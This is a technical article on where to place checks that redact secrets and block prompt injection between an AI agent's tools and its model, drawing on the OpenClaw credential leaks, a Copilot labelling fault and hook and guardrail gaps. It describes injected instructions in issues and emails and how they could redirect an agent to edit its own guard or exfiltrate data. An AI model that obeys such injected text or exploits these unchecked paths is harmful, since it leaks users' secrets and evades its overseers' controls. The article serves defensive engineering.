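# Chokepoints for enforcing data-flow rules between tools and models in AI agents

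## How tool results reach a model, and what it means to check all of them

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model take actions as well as write, such as searching a mailbox, reading a file, fetching a web page or running a command. Each of these abilities is a tool, and whatever a tool returns to the program, including error messages, is a tool result. Some tool results contain secrets, and others contain text from strangers, so developers set rules on how data may flow between the tools and the model. For example, a rule might say that no password may reach the model, or that customer records may not go to an outside address. A chokepoint is one component that every tool result must pass through before it reaches the model, so that developers can apply such rules in one place instead of separately in the code that handles each tool.

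Most of the reasoning behind chokepoints dates from the early 1970s, when designers of shared computers had to keep users with different permissions apart.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, runs the tools and assembles what the model reads, and the two take turns in a cycle known as the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text and images it will send to the model in one request. At first it contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's message. The model replies with either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the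 context, and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies without requesting a tool.

A model's request to call a tool has no effect by itself. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) stress in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the application decides whether to execute it. Deterministic code can therefore enforce a rule both before the call runs and before its result enters the model's context.

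The second chance matters because the context accumulates. According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, part of the documentation for its Copilot command-line agent, the model receives every earlier tool call and result on each new call. A password that enters the context at the third step is therefore sent again at every later step. It can be removed afterwards, but that takes extra computation. Model providers cache the computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, and Bolin explains that the cache only helps if the new prompt starts with exactly the same text as the old one. If an early tool result is edited, the provider has to process everything after the edit again. Redacting a tool result, which means deleting or masking part of it, avoids this extra work if it happens before the harness appends the result to the context.

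Some tool results don't come from ordinary tools. In the agent toolkit that Anthropic documents, the model receives a rejection message as the tool result when the harness denies a call. If the agent hands a task to a sub-agent, which has its own context, only the sub-agent's final response comes back as the tool result. A check on all tool results has to cover both cases.

### A triage agent for public issues

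Consider an agent that triages issues for a software project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It sorts the bug reports and requests that people post on the project's public page and writes first replies. The agent starts with an issue's number and has seven tools. It fetches the issue's text with `read_issue`, reads and edits project files with `read_file` and `write_file`, and publishes replies with `post_comment`. It also has a shell for running commands on the machine, a memory store for keeping notes between runs, and a sub-agent for longer searches. A settings file on the same machine contains the password to the project's test database.

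Real projects run agents much like this one. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, collected 13,392 automated workflows from 10,792 repositories that use AI components for jobs such as issue triage and code review. They built a program that traces text from strangers to the agent's prompt and on to sensitive operations. It flagged 519 suspected flaws, and the researchers confirmed that 496 of them (95.6%) could be exploited by someone who can post issues and comments but has no access to the project's settings or secrets. That percentage doesn't account for flaws the program missed, so the true number may well be higher. Of 1,033 reusable AI components the team examined, only 21 had an explicit control over who may trigger them.

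### Secrets going out, instructions coming in

The triage agent can leak a secret without any attacker. A stranger reports that the tests fail, the agent runs them in the shell, and the error message contains the database address with the password in it. The agent then quotes the error in a public comment.

Whether the harm begins with the comment or earlier depends on whom the maintainers distrust. Costa and colleagues assume that no adversary can watch the traffic between harness and model, so a password in the context does no damage until a tool call sends it out. An organisation that does not want its passwords on a model provider's servers will want to keep them out of the context. Redacting tool results directly serves that stricter rule, while a check on outgoing calls happens after the model has already received the password.

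The other harm, prompt injection, runs in the opposite direction. Someone hides instructions in data that the agent reads, in order to redirect it. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails for a manager, while one of those emails contains an order to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. This can work because the harness turns the whole conversation into a single string of text before the model reads it. Markers in that string show which part came from the user and which from a tool, but nothing forces the model to treat the tool's part only as data. Anyone with an account can try this on the triage agent by opening an issue.

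The two harms are worse together, since injected instructions can make the agent look for secrets it would otherwise have left alone. Microsoft (2026) recommends that no AI workflow combine untrusted input, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate outside. The triage agent has all three. The simplest protection would be to move the database password to another machine, and maintainers who can do so should. But many agents need their secrets to do their work, so their developers have to control the flow of data instead.

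### Masking in each tool, or checking on one path

Suppose the maintainers adopt the rule that no password may reach the model. They can enforce it at the call sites, the places in the code where the harness calls one particular tool and handles its result:

```
text = read_file(path)
context.append(mask_secrets(text))
```

They then need a similar line for the shell, for the memory store and for each of the other tools, and again for whatever tool somebody adds next spring. Or they can route every tool through one function:

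```
result = run_tool(name, arguments)
context.append(check(name, arguments, result))
```

If only one line in the program appends to the context, a check at that line covers new tools without their developers having to think of it.

In practice, agents enforce rules inside individual tools, on a path that all tools share, or both. Codex CLI's sandbox, which limits the files and network connections that a command can use, covers only its own shell tool. Bolin notes that tools from outside servers must enforce their own guardrails. Many of those servers follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Its November 2025 text (Model Context Protocol, 2025) requires servers to sanitise their outputs, which leaves that work to each tool's author. It only recommends that the client, on the harness's side, validate results before passing them to the model, though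 this check could sit on a shared path.

The one real advantage of checking at the call site is that more information is available there. The code for `read_file` can use the fact that it has just opened the settings file, whereas a shared component has only what the harness passes to it, which is why the second fragment passes along the tool's name and arguments. The weakness is that a developer can protect one tool and overlook another. Microsoft found this in a coding agent whose shell ran without the machine's secrets, while its file-reading tool still had access to them.

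### Principles from the 1970s

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes that weakness. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel studying the problem had to assume that some legitimate user was hostile. It objected that the builders of existing systems had added security techniques ad hoc, so nobody could tell whether every part that needed a control had one.

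The panel proposed the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach a file, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that user's programs may do. Anderson requires any mechanism that implements the idea to resist tampering, to be invoked every time, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely. The report applies these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system for input and output. Most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, which broke the second requirement. The operating system could not itself serve as the monitor, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to meet the third.

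All three requirements carry over to the triage agent:

- **Tampering.** The agent has `write_file` and a shell. If the checking code sits in a folder that these tools can change, an injected instruction can lead the agent to edit its own guard.
- **Invocation.** The check has to see error messages, sub-agent answers and notes from the memory store as well as ordinary results. It also matters what counts as an event. *Kairos* (2026), a design for agents that builds on the reference monitor, places the check at the host machine's input and output, because a monitor at the point where the harness dispatches tools sees only the actions that the agent declares.
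- **Size.** A few hundred lines of pattern matching may be testable. A second language model acting as the check is not, at least in Anderson's sense, since nobody can try all the inputs that might fool it.

Anderson adds that if the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. Everything that must be correct for a rule to hold is now called trusted code. If masking happens at call sites, the trusted code includes the code that handles results for all seven tools.

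Three years later, in 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles drawn from experience with such systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The one closest to a chokepoint is complete mediation, which requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. This applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrust shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. For an agent, the counterpart of recovery is resuming a saved session, when the harness loads old tool results back into the context.

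Fail-safe defaults deny access unless a rule explicitly permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder favor them because a mistake in a mechanism that grants permissions tends to block legitimate access, which people soon notice, while a mistake in one that lists exclusions tends to allow access it should refuse, which may go unnoticed. A chokepoint that follows this principle withholds the results of any new tool until somebody writes a rule for it, which causes some over-redaction, the redaction of content that was never sensitive.

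Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism is to keep a design as small and simple as possible, because ordinary use does not reveal unwanted paths and only close inspection will. Another of their principles, least common mechanism, is a reason to avoid chokepoints. Under this principle, designers should minimize machinery that all users share and depend on, since a mistake in it harms everyone and each user has to be satisfied with it. Saltzer and Schroeder offer their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a builder can still concentrate checks in one component but should give it much more scrutiny than any single call site would get.

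### Labels, taint, sinks and capabilities

A check needs something to decide on, and four terms from computer security describe what it can use.

A label on data records who may read it, called its confidentiality, and whether outsiders could have written it, called its integrity. In the triage agent, text from `read_issue` would carry the label "public, written by outsiders", and the settings file would carry "maintainers only, written by maintainers". When the harness combines the two, the result takes the stricter value for each property, giving "maintainers only, written by outsiders". The practice predates agents. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a system called ADEPT that marked every output file with the highest classification among its inputs.

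Taint is a label that marks data by its origin, and taint tracking carries that label to everything derived from the data. If an agent summarises a stranger's issue and saves the summary to its memory store, the summary is tainted even if it contains none of the stranger's own words. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) defines taint in a language model causally, so new text is tainted if tainted text contributed to its content. Nobody can reliably tell this from the model's output, so the basic method of Costa and colleagues assumes that the whole context contributed. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, traces this line of defence to Denning's 1976 work on permitted flows between classes of information.

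A sink is a tool or channel through which data leaves the agent or changes something outside it. `post_comment` is the obvious one in the triage agent. The shell is also a sink, because a command can open a network connection. It also brings in text from outsiders when a command downloads a file.

A capability, in the security sense, is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants a specific right to use it. (In writing about AI, the word usually means what a model is able to do.) The harness could give the triage agent only a token for commenting on issue 4127. A hidden instruction to comment on another project's page would then fail because the agent would have no token for that page.

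### A check that runs can still be wrong

A chokepoint guarantees that a check runs, but the check can still be wrong. If the masking rule recognises passwords by their usual format, and the database password is an ordinary English word, the component will inspect the tool result and still pass the password on to the model.

*Agenra* (2026) describes a reference monitor for agents' tool calls whose core functions have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Even with these proofs, the application has to supply the policy, including which sources are trustworthy and where to look up an address. If an attacker has taken over the address directory, the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly and gets the wrong recipient. The monitor also cannot enforce a needed rule that nobody wrote into the policy.

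Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can lead to false confidence in the system as a whole. A chokepoint's coverage and correctness need different evidence. A reviewer can establish coverage from the program's structure, by looking for any line that adds to the context without going through the check. Correctness depends on the data, so the reviewer has to run realistic tool results through the check and count the harmless ones it flags and the sensitive ones it misses.

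## When redaction at each call site fails, and what one shared path changes

Between February and June 2026, the maintainers of OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running AI agents, fixed a series of credential leaks, most of them in the code that reports the platform's own settings. Some leaks came through code that did no redaction, and others happened because the redaction missed the secret. The code changes and advisories are public, so OpenClaw's history is a fair test of how much a chokepoint would have helped.

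### OpenClaw's leaks, patch by patch

OpenClaw connects agents to chat services such as Slack, Discord and Telegram. Its central server, called the Gateway, keeps the tokens and keys for all these services in one configuration. (For agents in general, a gateway is a separate process that relays traffic between an agent and its tools.) Other programs, such as a browser-based control panel, read the configuration by calling the `config.get` method.

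At the start of February, `config.get` returned the whole configuration in plain text. According to OpenClaw's *security* commit, any connected client could read the chat tokens, the model providers' API keys and the Gateway's own login tokens. If the operator had turned off device authentication, the control panel could read them without logging in. The fix, which OpenClaw's *docs(changelog): curate 2026.2.6* lists under the release of 6 February, added a function that checks the name of each configuration field and replaces the value with a fixed marker if the name contains "token", "password", "secret" or a spelling of "API key".

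The reply carried three copies of the configuration: the settings in use, the parsed file and the raw text of the file. The function cleaned all three and then assembled the new reply:

```
return {
  ...snapshot,
  config: redactedConfig,
  raw: redactedRaw,
  parsed: redactedParsed,
};
```

The line with the three dots copies every field of the old reply, and the lines after it overwrite the three copies that the maintainers knew about. Any other field goes out unchanged.

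The same commit also had to handle writes. When a client changed a setting, the Gateway returned the whole new configuration, including secrets, so the maintainers had to mask that response too. The control panel also sends the configuration back when the user saves it, which would have overwritten every stored secret with its marker. The maintainers therefore added code that replaces each marker with the stored secret before writing.

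Two more paths surfaced later in February. An agent can use the `sessions_history` tool to read transcripts of earlier conversations, and the tool's output goes straight to the model. Until OpenClaw's *fix(security): OC-07 redact session history credentials and enforce webhook secret*, nothing masked the credentials in those transcripts. The change runs a text filter from the logging code over each message before the tool shortens long messages to 4,000 characters. The order matters because cutting first could leave half a key that no pattern recognises. The other path was the terminal command `openclaw config get`. According to OpenClaw's *security(cli): redact sensitive values in config get output*, the command printed raw values even though the project already had a redactor. The fix, shipped in version 2026.2.22, added one call to that redactor.

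In the next leaks, the redactor ran but let secrets through. Channel settings include web addresses, which can contain credentials. OSV's *CVE-2026-35644* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how clients with read permission could collect credentials from the `baseUrl` and `httpUrl` fields through `config.get` and a second method, `channels.status`. The February tests had confirmed that `baseUrl` came through unmasked, because the test writers thought the field was harmless. The maintainers fixed this on 22 March.

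Nine days later the maintainers fixed the exposure of the private key for Nostr, a messaging protocol in which whoever holds that key can post as the account. The field's name, `privateKey`, contains none of the words on the February list, so the key was readable through `config.get`, as OSV's *CVE-2026-41385* (2026) records. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32213* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' assessment that the configuration still treated the key as an ordinary string. According to Miggo's *GHSA-jjw7-3vjf-fg5j*, the maintainers added a pattern for "private key" and changed the field's declared type to one that OpenClaw uses for secrets.

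By April the reply also contained the configuration under two more names, `sourceConfig` and `runtimeConfig`, and the copying line let both through. OSV's *GHSA-8372-7vhw-cm6q* (2026) reports that both survived redaction, exposing the provider keys, login material and chat credentials that the February fix was meant to hide. NVD's *CVE-2026-43528* (2026), the US government's record of the same flaw, lists a severity score of 7.1 out of 10. The February tests could not have caught the leak because neither alias is among the ten fields in their sample replies. Version 2026.4.14 overwrites the two extra fields by name and tests for both.

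The last leak in the series came through a different path, OpenClaw's export of trajectories (records of an agent's runs). Until version 2026.6.1, this export bypassed credential redaction, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-62211* (2026).

### From gateway clients to a model

Most of these advisories concern programs that connect to the Gateway with permission to read its settings, and none reports that a secret reached a language model. The pattern still applies to agents, because the agent has a tool that reads the same data. The tool's April source code (OpenClaw, 2026) calls `config.get` and returns the reply to the model as a tool result, without masking anything itself. OpenClaw's *Config RPC (programmatic updates)* confirms that the agent's tool and outside clients go through the same handlers. A single tool call could therefore have put any field the redactor missed into the model's context.

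OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* lets only the owner use the tool that reads the configuration, because reading it can expose secrets. It also advises operators to deny the tool to any agent that handles untrusted content.

Masking secrets inside `config.get` also leaves them exposed at other call sites. The documentation on credentials warns that an agent can bypass the masking by opening the settings file with its file or shell tools (OpenClaw names `openclaw.json` and `.env` among the files at risk). The developer who wrote the file-reading tool had no reason to think about masking chat tokens.

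The table compares the leaks that happened with a hypothetical design in which OpenClaw ran its February rules once, over every complete tool result on its way to the model.

| Leak, with the release that fixed it | February rules on one shared path |
|---|---|
| Whole configuration in plain text (2026.2.6) | Masked |
| Session transcripts (February) | Masked where a credential has a recognisable format |
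| Terminal command output (2026.2.22) | Masked only if the value has a recognisable format, since the field name is gone |
| Credentials inside web addresses (2026.3.22) | Probably missed |
| Nostr private key (2026.3.31) | Missed |
| Two extra copies of the configuration (2026.4.14) | Masked, because the rules would run on the whole reply |
| Exported run records (2026.6.1) | Not covered, because an export does not go to the model |

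The shared path would have prevented leaks where redaction was missing or covered only part of the data, provided it ran the rules over the whole result. The extra copies leaked from inside a function that the maintainers had written to clean that reply. The shared path would not have helped when a rule failed to recognise the secret, and a model could defeat pattern matching on any path by asking the shell to print the settings file in an encoded form.

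### The Copilot labelling fault

A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat in the same months also looks like a missed path, though the evidence is thinner. Copilot Chat answers questions using the user's own mail and documents. An organisation can give a message a label such as "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. On 21 January 2026 customers began to report that Copilot was summarising labelled mail anyway.

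Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's notice of 3 February, which gives the cause as a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Mail in other folders did not appear to be affected. Microsoft was rolling out a repair by 10 February. After the repair reached their organisation, a writer for the site tested Copilot with a confidential message about an invented project. Copilot answered that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content, which is how the policy should work. Because the repair was already in place, the test does not reproduce the fault.

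Microsoft told reporters that Copilot Chat could return labelled mail that the user had written and that sat in those two folders in desktop Outlook. Its statement, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, said this "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see." Microsoft said its access controls and data protection policies had remained intact, but conceded that Copilot was designed to exclude protected content and had not done so. It fixed the problem with a "configuration update". Knutsson (2026), in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*, notes that Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations the bug affected.

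One possible explanation is that the code that fetched mail from most folders applied the policy and the code for Sent Items and Drafts did not. The sharp difference between folders supports this, but Microsoft's wording also fits other explanations. Both folders hold mail that the user wrote, so the check may have handled authorship wrongly. A shared check that ran everywhere but had a wrong exception for certain folders would have produced the same symptoms, and a configuration change would have fixed it. Until Microsoft publishes the cause, the fault is weak evidence for a chokepoint. It is better evidence for testing with a labelled item in every location the tool can read, since a test that used only the inbox would have passed while the fault was present.

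Every user could already read the mail that Copilot summarised, so checking only who receives the answer would not have revealed a problem. The organisations had adopted the stricter rule that the model itself must not process the content.

### Sixty call sites against one chokepoint

The argument for a chokepoint is often that redacting at every call site creates more chances for a mistake. Suppose an agent has sixty call sites, and developers get the redaction right at each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all sixty are right is 0.99^60, or about 0.55, so there is about a 45% chance of at least one gap. A single chokepoint built with the same care has a 1% chance of being wrong.

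That comparison flatters the chokepoint, because a fault in it affects every path at once:

| | Sixty call sites | One chokepoint |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one path leaks | 45% | 1% |
| Expected number of leaking paths | 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 | 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 |
| Average number of leaking paths, given a fault | 1.3 | 60 |

Which row matters depends on the harm. If every path can reveal the same database password, one leak does nearly all the damage, so the first row matters most. If each path carries a different customer's records, the damage grows with the number of leaking paths, and the two designs do the same damage on average. In that case, the chokepoint is riskier for an organisation that could survive one or two leaks but not sixty.

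The 45% also depends on mistakes being independent, and they rarely are. Developers copy the line from the previous tool or call the same masking function, and an error in that function affects every site that calls it. If mistakes are positively correlated, the chance of at least one leak is between 1% and 45%, but the expected number of leaks is still 0.6.

The calculation also assumes that the 99% figure holds when a tool call fails, but errors can easily bypass the masking. If `read_file` raises an error, the program never reaches the line that masks its result, and a general error handler elsewhere may append the error message instead. Error messages can contain secrets. OSV's *GHSA-chf7-jq6g-qrwv* (2026) describes how Telegram bot tokens, which are part of each request's URL, could appear in OpenClaw's error messages, which the program then logged unmasked. A developer who tests only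 successful calls would not see such a leak.

One shared path reduces the expected number of leaking paths only if it has a lower error rate than an average call site, keeps its error rate from rising as the agent grows, or is quicker to repair.

#### Concentrated review

A team with sixty call sites and sixty hours for security review can spend one hour on each site or all sixty on the chokepoint. If the extra review cuts the chokepoint's chance of error from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of leaking paths falls from 0.6 to 0.06. The chokepoint lowers this number whenever its chance of error is below the average call site's, however many sites there are.

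OpenClaw gives some idea of what such attention achieves. The February redactor came with 335 lines of tests for 168 lines of code, while the fix to the terminal command came with one test. The redactor's tests cover nested accounts, short passwords, numbers in place of text and a settings file that fails to parse, but they miss the private key and the aliases because the developers tested only the fields they had thought of. The project's history can't be used to calculate an error rate because it records the paths that leaked but not those that were correct from the beginning.

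#### Coverage of new tools

The difference between the designs grows as people add tools. Suppose outside contributors add ten more and handle the redaction correctly only 90% of the time. With call sites, the chance of at least one leaking path rises from 45% to 81%, and the expected number of leaking paths rises from 0.6 to 1.6. With the chokepoint, the chance stays at 1% and the expected number rises only from 0.6 to 0.7, provided the new tools' results go through it and its rules fit their data. Call sites also need retesting with every addition, whereas a test confirming that the chokepoint runs on everything stays valid until someone changes the path.

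OpenClaw had a comparable problem with what the model may write. Its agent could edit the configuration, so the maintainers kept a list of settings that the model must not change. In the April source code, the list has six entries, all about running commands, and a separate check covers settings already marked as dangerous. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) reports that the list did not keep up as the configuration grew. A prompt-injected model could have changed settings for network traffic, credential forwarding or operator policy, and the changes would have survived a restart. Version 2026.4.23 reversed the default, letting the agent change only a few named settings. The maintainers rated the flaw high even though only the owner could use the tool, because "the model/agent is not a trusted principal". The advisory concerns writes rather than tool results, but as in the Nostr leak, a new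 field was missing from a list that someone had to remember to extend.

Logging has moved in the same direction. OpenClaw's *Secrets and storage* now describes redaction of logs and transcripts as always on, with no setting to disable it.

Web developers faced this choice earlier with injection bugs. In SQL injection, a program pastes a visitor's text into a database query, and the database executes that text as a command. The call-site remedy is to clean the text wherever the program builds a query. Google engineers, including Christoph Kern, instead replaced the interfaces that accepted any string with ones that accept only a special query type, an approach they call safe coding. Ordinary code can build that type only from text fixed in the program, and the visitor's input is passed separately. A developer who forgets the rule gets a compiler error. An agent's harness can do the same by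 letting the function that appends to the context accept only values that the check has produced.

A database interface can separate commands from data exactly, because the programmer wrote the commands, but types can't identify which strings in a web page are secret. Safe coding therefore supports the claim that developers can rule out omissions, but it provides much less evidence about how often a redaction rule will be right.

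#### One place to repair

Suppose that someone using the agent would notice a leak on any one path after fifty weeks on average. With redaction at each call site, the expected 0.6 gaps each stay open for fifty weeks, giving 30 path-weeks of exposure. If the chokepoint fails, all sixty paths leak at once, so someone notices after about six days, and one repair closes them all. That failure would cause 50 path-weeks of exposure, but it has only a 1% chance of happening, so the expected exposure is half a path-week.

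The sixtyfold difference rests on the generous assumptions that whoever notices the leak reports it and that the fault is visible on every path. An attacker would also find the leak sixty times sooner, and could do a great deal in six days. A chokepoint that has stopped working would be visible on every path, but a rule that misses one rare kind of key shows up only where that key occurs. OpenClaw's redactor had been in place for 53 days when the maintainers repaired the Nostr leak. When they repaired a fault in the shared handler, however, the fix covered both outside clients and the agent's own tool.

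### When call-site handling is enough, or better

A shared path offers little gain when an agent has few tools. If each call site has a 99% chance of redacting correctly, three call sites leave a 3% chance of at least one gap, and the triage agent's seven leave 7%. A chokepoint written in a hurry might have a 5% chance of being wrong. It would then be more likely to leak than five or fewer call sites, and its expected number of leaking paths would be higher for any number of tools, because one error affects every path. The 7% is optimistic for the triage agent because its shell can run any command and so returns many kinds of data through one call site. A small agent whose tools each return one kind of data, such as a weather forecast or a calendar, is a better candidate for call-site handling.

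A tool sometimes has information that is lost by the time its result reaches a shared path. For example, `openclaw config get gateway.auth.token` prints the bare token without its field name, so a component that sees only the output can't tell that the random-looking string is a secret. The maintainers therefore masked the configuration first, while each value still had its name, and then looked up the requested field. A shared check could do as well only if the harness gave it the command and it understood the syntax, or if it had a list of the actual secrets to search for. OpenClaw's redactor already uses such a list for the raw text of the settings file. It collects every value that has a sensitive name and deletes those values wherever they occur, starting with the longest so that deleting a short password doesn't leave behind pieces of a longer one that contains it.

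Name-based rules also mask harmless fields. The February list masked `maxTokens`, a limit on text length, until OpenClaw's *fix(config): avoid redacting maxTokens-like fields* exempted it. Whoever wrote the settings file would have known that `privateKey` is a credential and `maxTokens` is not.

The tool's author can also avoid fetching the secret, which is safer than removing it later. OpenClaw's documentation tells agents to look up the description of a single setting before they ask for the whole configuration, and a client that only needs to know whether a change succeeded can request a summary that omits the settings. OpenClaw also lets operators store a reference to a credential in the settings file instead of the credential, so an agent that opens the file finds the reference. These measures leave less for a chokepoint to catch, since it can only act on what a tool has already returned.

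The repair of the Nostr leak combined the two approaches. The part of the program that defines the field now declares it secret, and the shared redactor removes it. A harness can work the same way: each tool declares which of its fields are secret, and one component enforces the rule on every result. If a developer forgets the declaration, that component still checks the result against its general patterns, so the omission weakens the protection but doesn't remove it.

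## Listing every path by which content reaches the model

A shared check protects only the content that goes through it, so anyone who builds or judges one needs a list of every path into the context. That list has to cover more than the tools. The triage agent has seven tools, but its standing instructions, its tool descriptions and any conversation that the harness restores from disk enter the context without a tool call. One tool can also have several paths, because a harness may handle the output of successful and failed commands in different functions.

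### Working backwards from the request

It is safer to start with the request that the harness sends to the model and trace each part of it back to its source:

1. Record complete requests at the last moment before they leave the harness, including tool descriptions and images. Use a copy of the system with made-up credentials, since the recordings will contain whatever the agent reads.
2. Divide each request into parts, and find the line of code that added each one.
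3. Follow the content back from that line to every person or program that can write it.
4. Note whether the check ran somewhere between the source and the request.
5. Repeat with runs that take unusual turns, such as a failed command, a refused call, a resumed session, or a conversation long enough for the harness to summarise it.
6. Search the code for any other place that adds to the request, because a recording shows only the paths that a particular run happened to take.

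The third step is the easiest to cut short. Suppose a recorded request from the triage agent contains the note "tests need the staging server", which the code shows came from the memory store. The agent wrote the note last week after reading an issue, so anyone with a GitHub account could have supplied the wording. Listing only "the agent" as the author would leave those people out.

Some frameworks offer a convenient place to record model input. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, developers can supply a function called `call_model_input_filter`. According to *Running agents*, a guide to the library's Python version, this function receives the finished instructions and input items immediately before each model call, after the SDK has merged in any saved session. It does not receive tool descriptions, so developers need to record those separately.

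The request contains everything the model reads only if the harness sends the full history and runs every tool itself. *Running agents* describes four ways to carry a conversation from one turn to the next, and two of them keep the history on OpenAI's servers. With those two, the request may contain only the newest turn, while the model also reads everything before it. Results from tools that the provider runs on its own servers can also reach the model without appearing in the request, so the inventory needs separate entries for server-side history and provider-run tools.

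### Failed and refused calls

Developers can attach their own functions, called hooks, to set points in the agent loop of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and of agents built with GitHub's Copilot SDK. Both products have a hook that receives a tool result and can replace it before the model reads it, but this hook runs only when the tool succeeds. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* recommends it for redaction.

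When a tool fails, Claude Code runs a different hook, which receives the error, generally the same text that the model gets. The hook can add a comment for the model but cannot change the error. GitHub also has a separate failure hook, which receives the error as a string and can return only additional context.

This is the most important gap for the triage agent. Claude Code treats a test run that exits with an error code as a failed call, and the error text contains the exit code followed by whatever the command printed. The masking hook doesn't run on failed calls, so the database password in the failing test's output would reach the model unmasked. A developer who tried the hook only on a passing test run would miss this gap because the hook works there.

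If the model names a tool that doesn't exist or supplies invalid arguments, Claude Code returns an error before any tool hooks run. If the user cancels a running tool, the model receives an interruption message and the failure hook doesn't run. The harness writes most of these messages, so they rarely contain secrets, but a message that repeats a rejected argument could expose one.

Tools also differ in which errors they report as failures. GitHub's sample code for the success hook checks for an `error` field and a non-zero exit code, so some errors evidently arrive as successful results. Finding out which ones requires making each tool fail and looking at the request.

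Even on the successful path, a hook can run without effect:

- Claude Code ignores a replacement that doesn't match the structure of a built-in tool's output, and the model gets the original. A shell result is an object with separate fields for normal output and errors, so a hook that returns a plain masked string changes nothing.
- A "block" decision from the same hook does not hide the result. Anthropic explains that the model still receives the original output, with the reason for the block beside it.
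- GitHub's sample redactor acts only if the tool result is a string, but the reference table on the same page gives the result's type as an object. If the table is right, the sample masks nothing.

### Hosted tools, built-in tools and handoffs

OpenAI calls the checks in its Agents SDK guardrails. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that gives the final answer. Tool guardrails run on the function tools the developer attaches them to. Function tools are tools the developer defines in code.

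According to OpenAI's *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of the guardrails guide for its JavaScript SDK, tool guardrails do not run on tools hosted by OpenAI or on the SDK's built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and applying patches. They also do not run on handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another. When a developer turns an agent into a tool for another agent, the SDK offers no direct setting for tool guardrails.

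An earlier English edition of OpenAI's *Guardrails* named the hosted and built-in tools but not handoffs. A reviewer who relied on it would have missed that path, which is a good reason to compare any documented list with recorded requests.

Arcjet, a company that sells security checks for agents, reviewed the documentation on 25 September 2026 and reports that tool guardrails can now also cover tools from local Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, if the developer configures them. They still don't cover hosted tools, built-in tools or handoffs. Arcjet has an interest in pointing out such limits, but it concedes that its own product doesn't cover hosted tools or handoffs on this SDK either. Adding a vendor's check therefore doesn't necessarily cover more paths.

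Hosted tools are the hardest to cover. If a built-in shell has no guardrail, the developer can replace it with a function tool that runs the same commands. But OpenAI explains that when a connection to an MCP server is hosted, its own service contacts the server and exchanges the calls and results. The developer's harness therefore cannot edit a result before the model reads it.

OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* accordingly recommends local or private connections when the developer's own program should control filtering or approvals. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes a connection type that triggers the calls locally but can still reach the same public servers.

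When one agent hands off to another, the SDK passes on the raw transcript by default, so a secret in the first agent's context also enters the second agent's context. An optional setting instead collapses the transcript, including text from tools and strangers, into a single message attributed to the assistant. This can be tidier, but a check that looks only at items marked as tool results would miss that text.

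### Content that arrives without a tool call

Users and harnesses put a lot of text into the context without a tool call. In Claude Code, when a user mentions a file with the `@` sign, the harness inserts its contents while building the prompt. No tool hook runs, not even one that guards the file-reading tool. To control these insertions, an administrator can add a rule that denies reading particular paths, which also applies to mentions, or turn off the insertion so that the model has to open the file with a tool.

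Skills, which are reusable prompts, have a similar gap. The hook that precedes tool calls runs when the model invokes a skill but not when the user types the skill's name, so a different hook has to cover that route. A skill's text can also include the output of shell commands.

Instruction files are harder to check. Claude Code loads files named `CLAUDE.md` at the start of a session, and loads more when the model enters a folder that contains one. A hook reports each load but can't block or change it. The harness doesn't report loads of `AGENTS.md`, a similar file, when it reads that file directly. The triage agent could use `write_file` to change an instruction file, and a later run would then read the agent's own text, which a stranger's issue may have influenced, as instructions from the maintainers.

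Tool descriptions come from whoever wrote the tool. If an outside company runs the server, it can change the descriptions at any time, and Anthropic lists no hook event that runs when a description enters the context.

### Reports, memory and earlier turns

A sub-agent's report does not always arrive as a tool result. In Claude Code, if the main agent waits for the sub-agent, the report comes back as the result of the tool call, and a hook can rewrite it. If the sub-agent works in the background, its report arrives as a new prompt. The prompt hook can block the report but cannot mask part of it. Scheduled tasks and messages from other sessions also arrive as prompts.

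In many harnesses, memory reaches the model by at least two paths. The agent can read its notes with a tool, or the harness can insert them at the start of a session. It is easy to check only the tool path, and attacks have succeeded through an unchecked memory path in at least one benchmark.

Restoring a conversation from storage brings back every old tool result without running any tool. Claude Code, for example, replays the text that hooks added to earlier turns instead of rerunning the hooks, so fixing a hook does not change text already stored.

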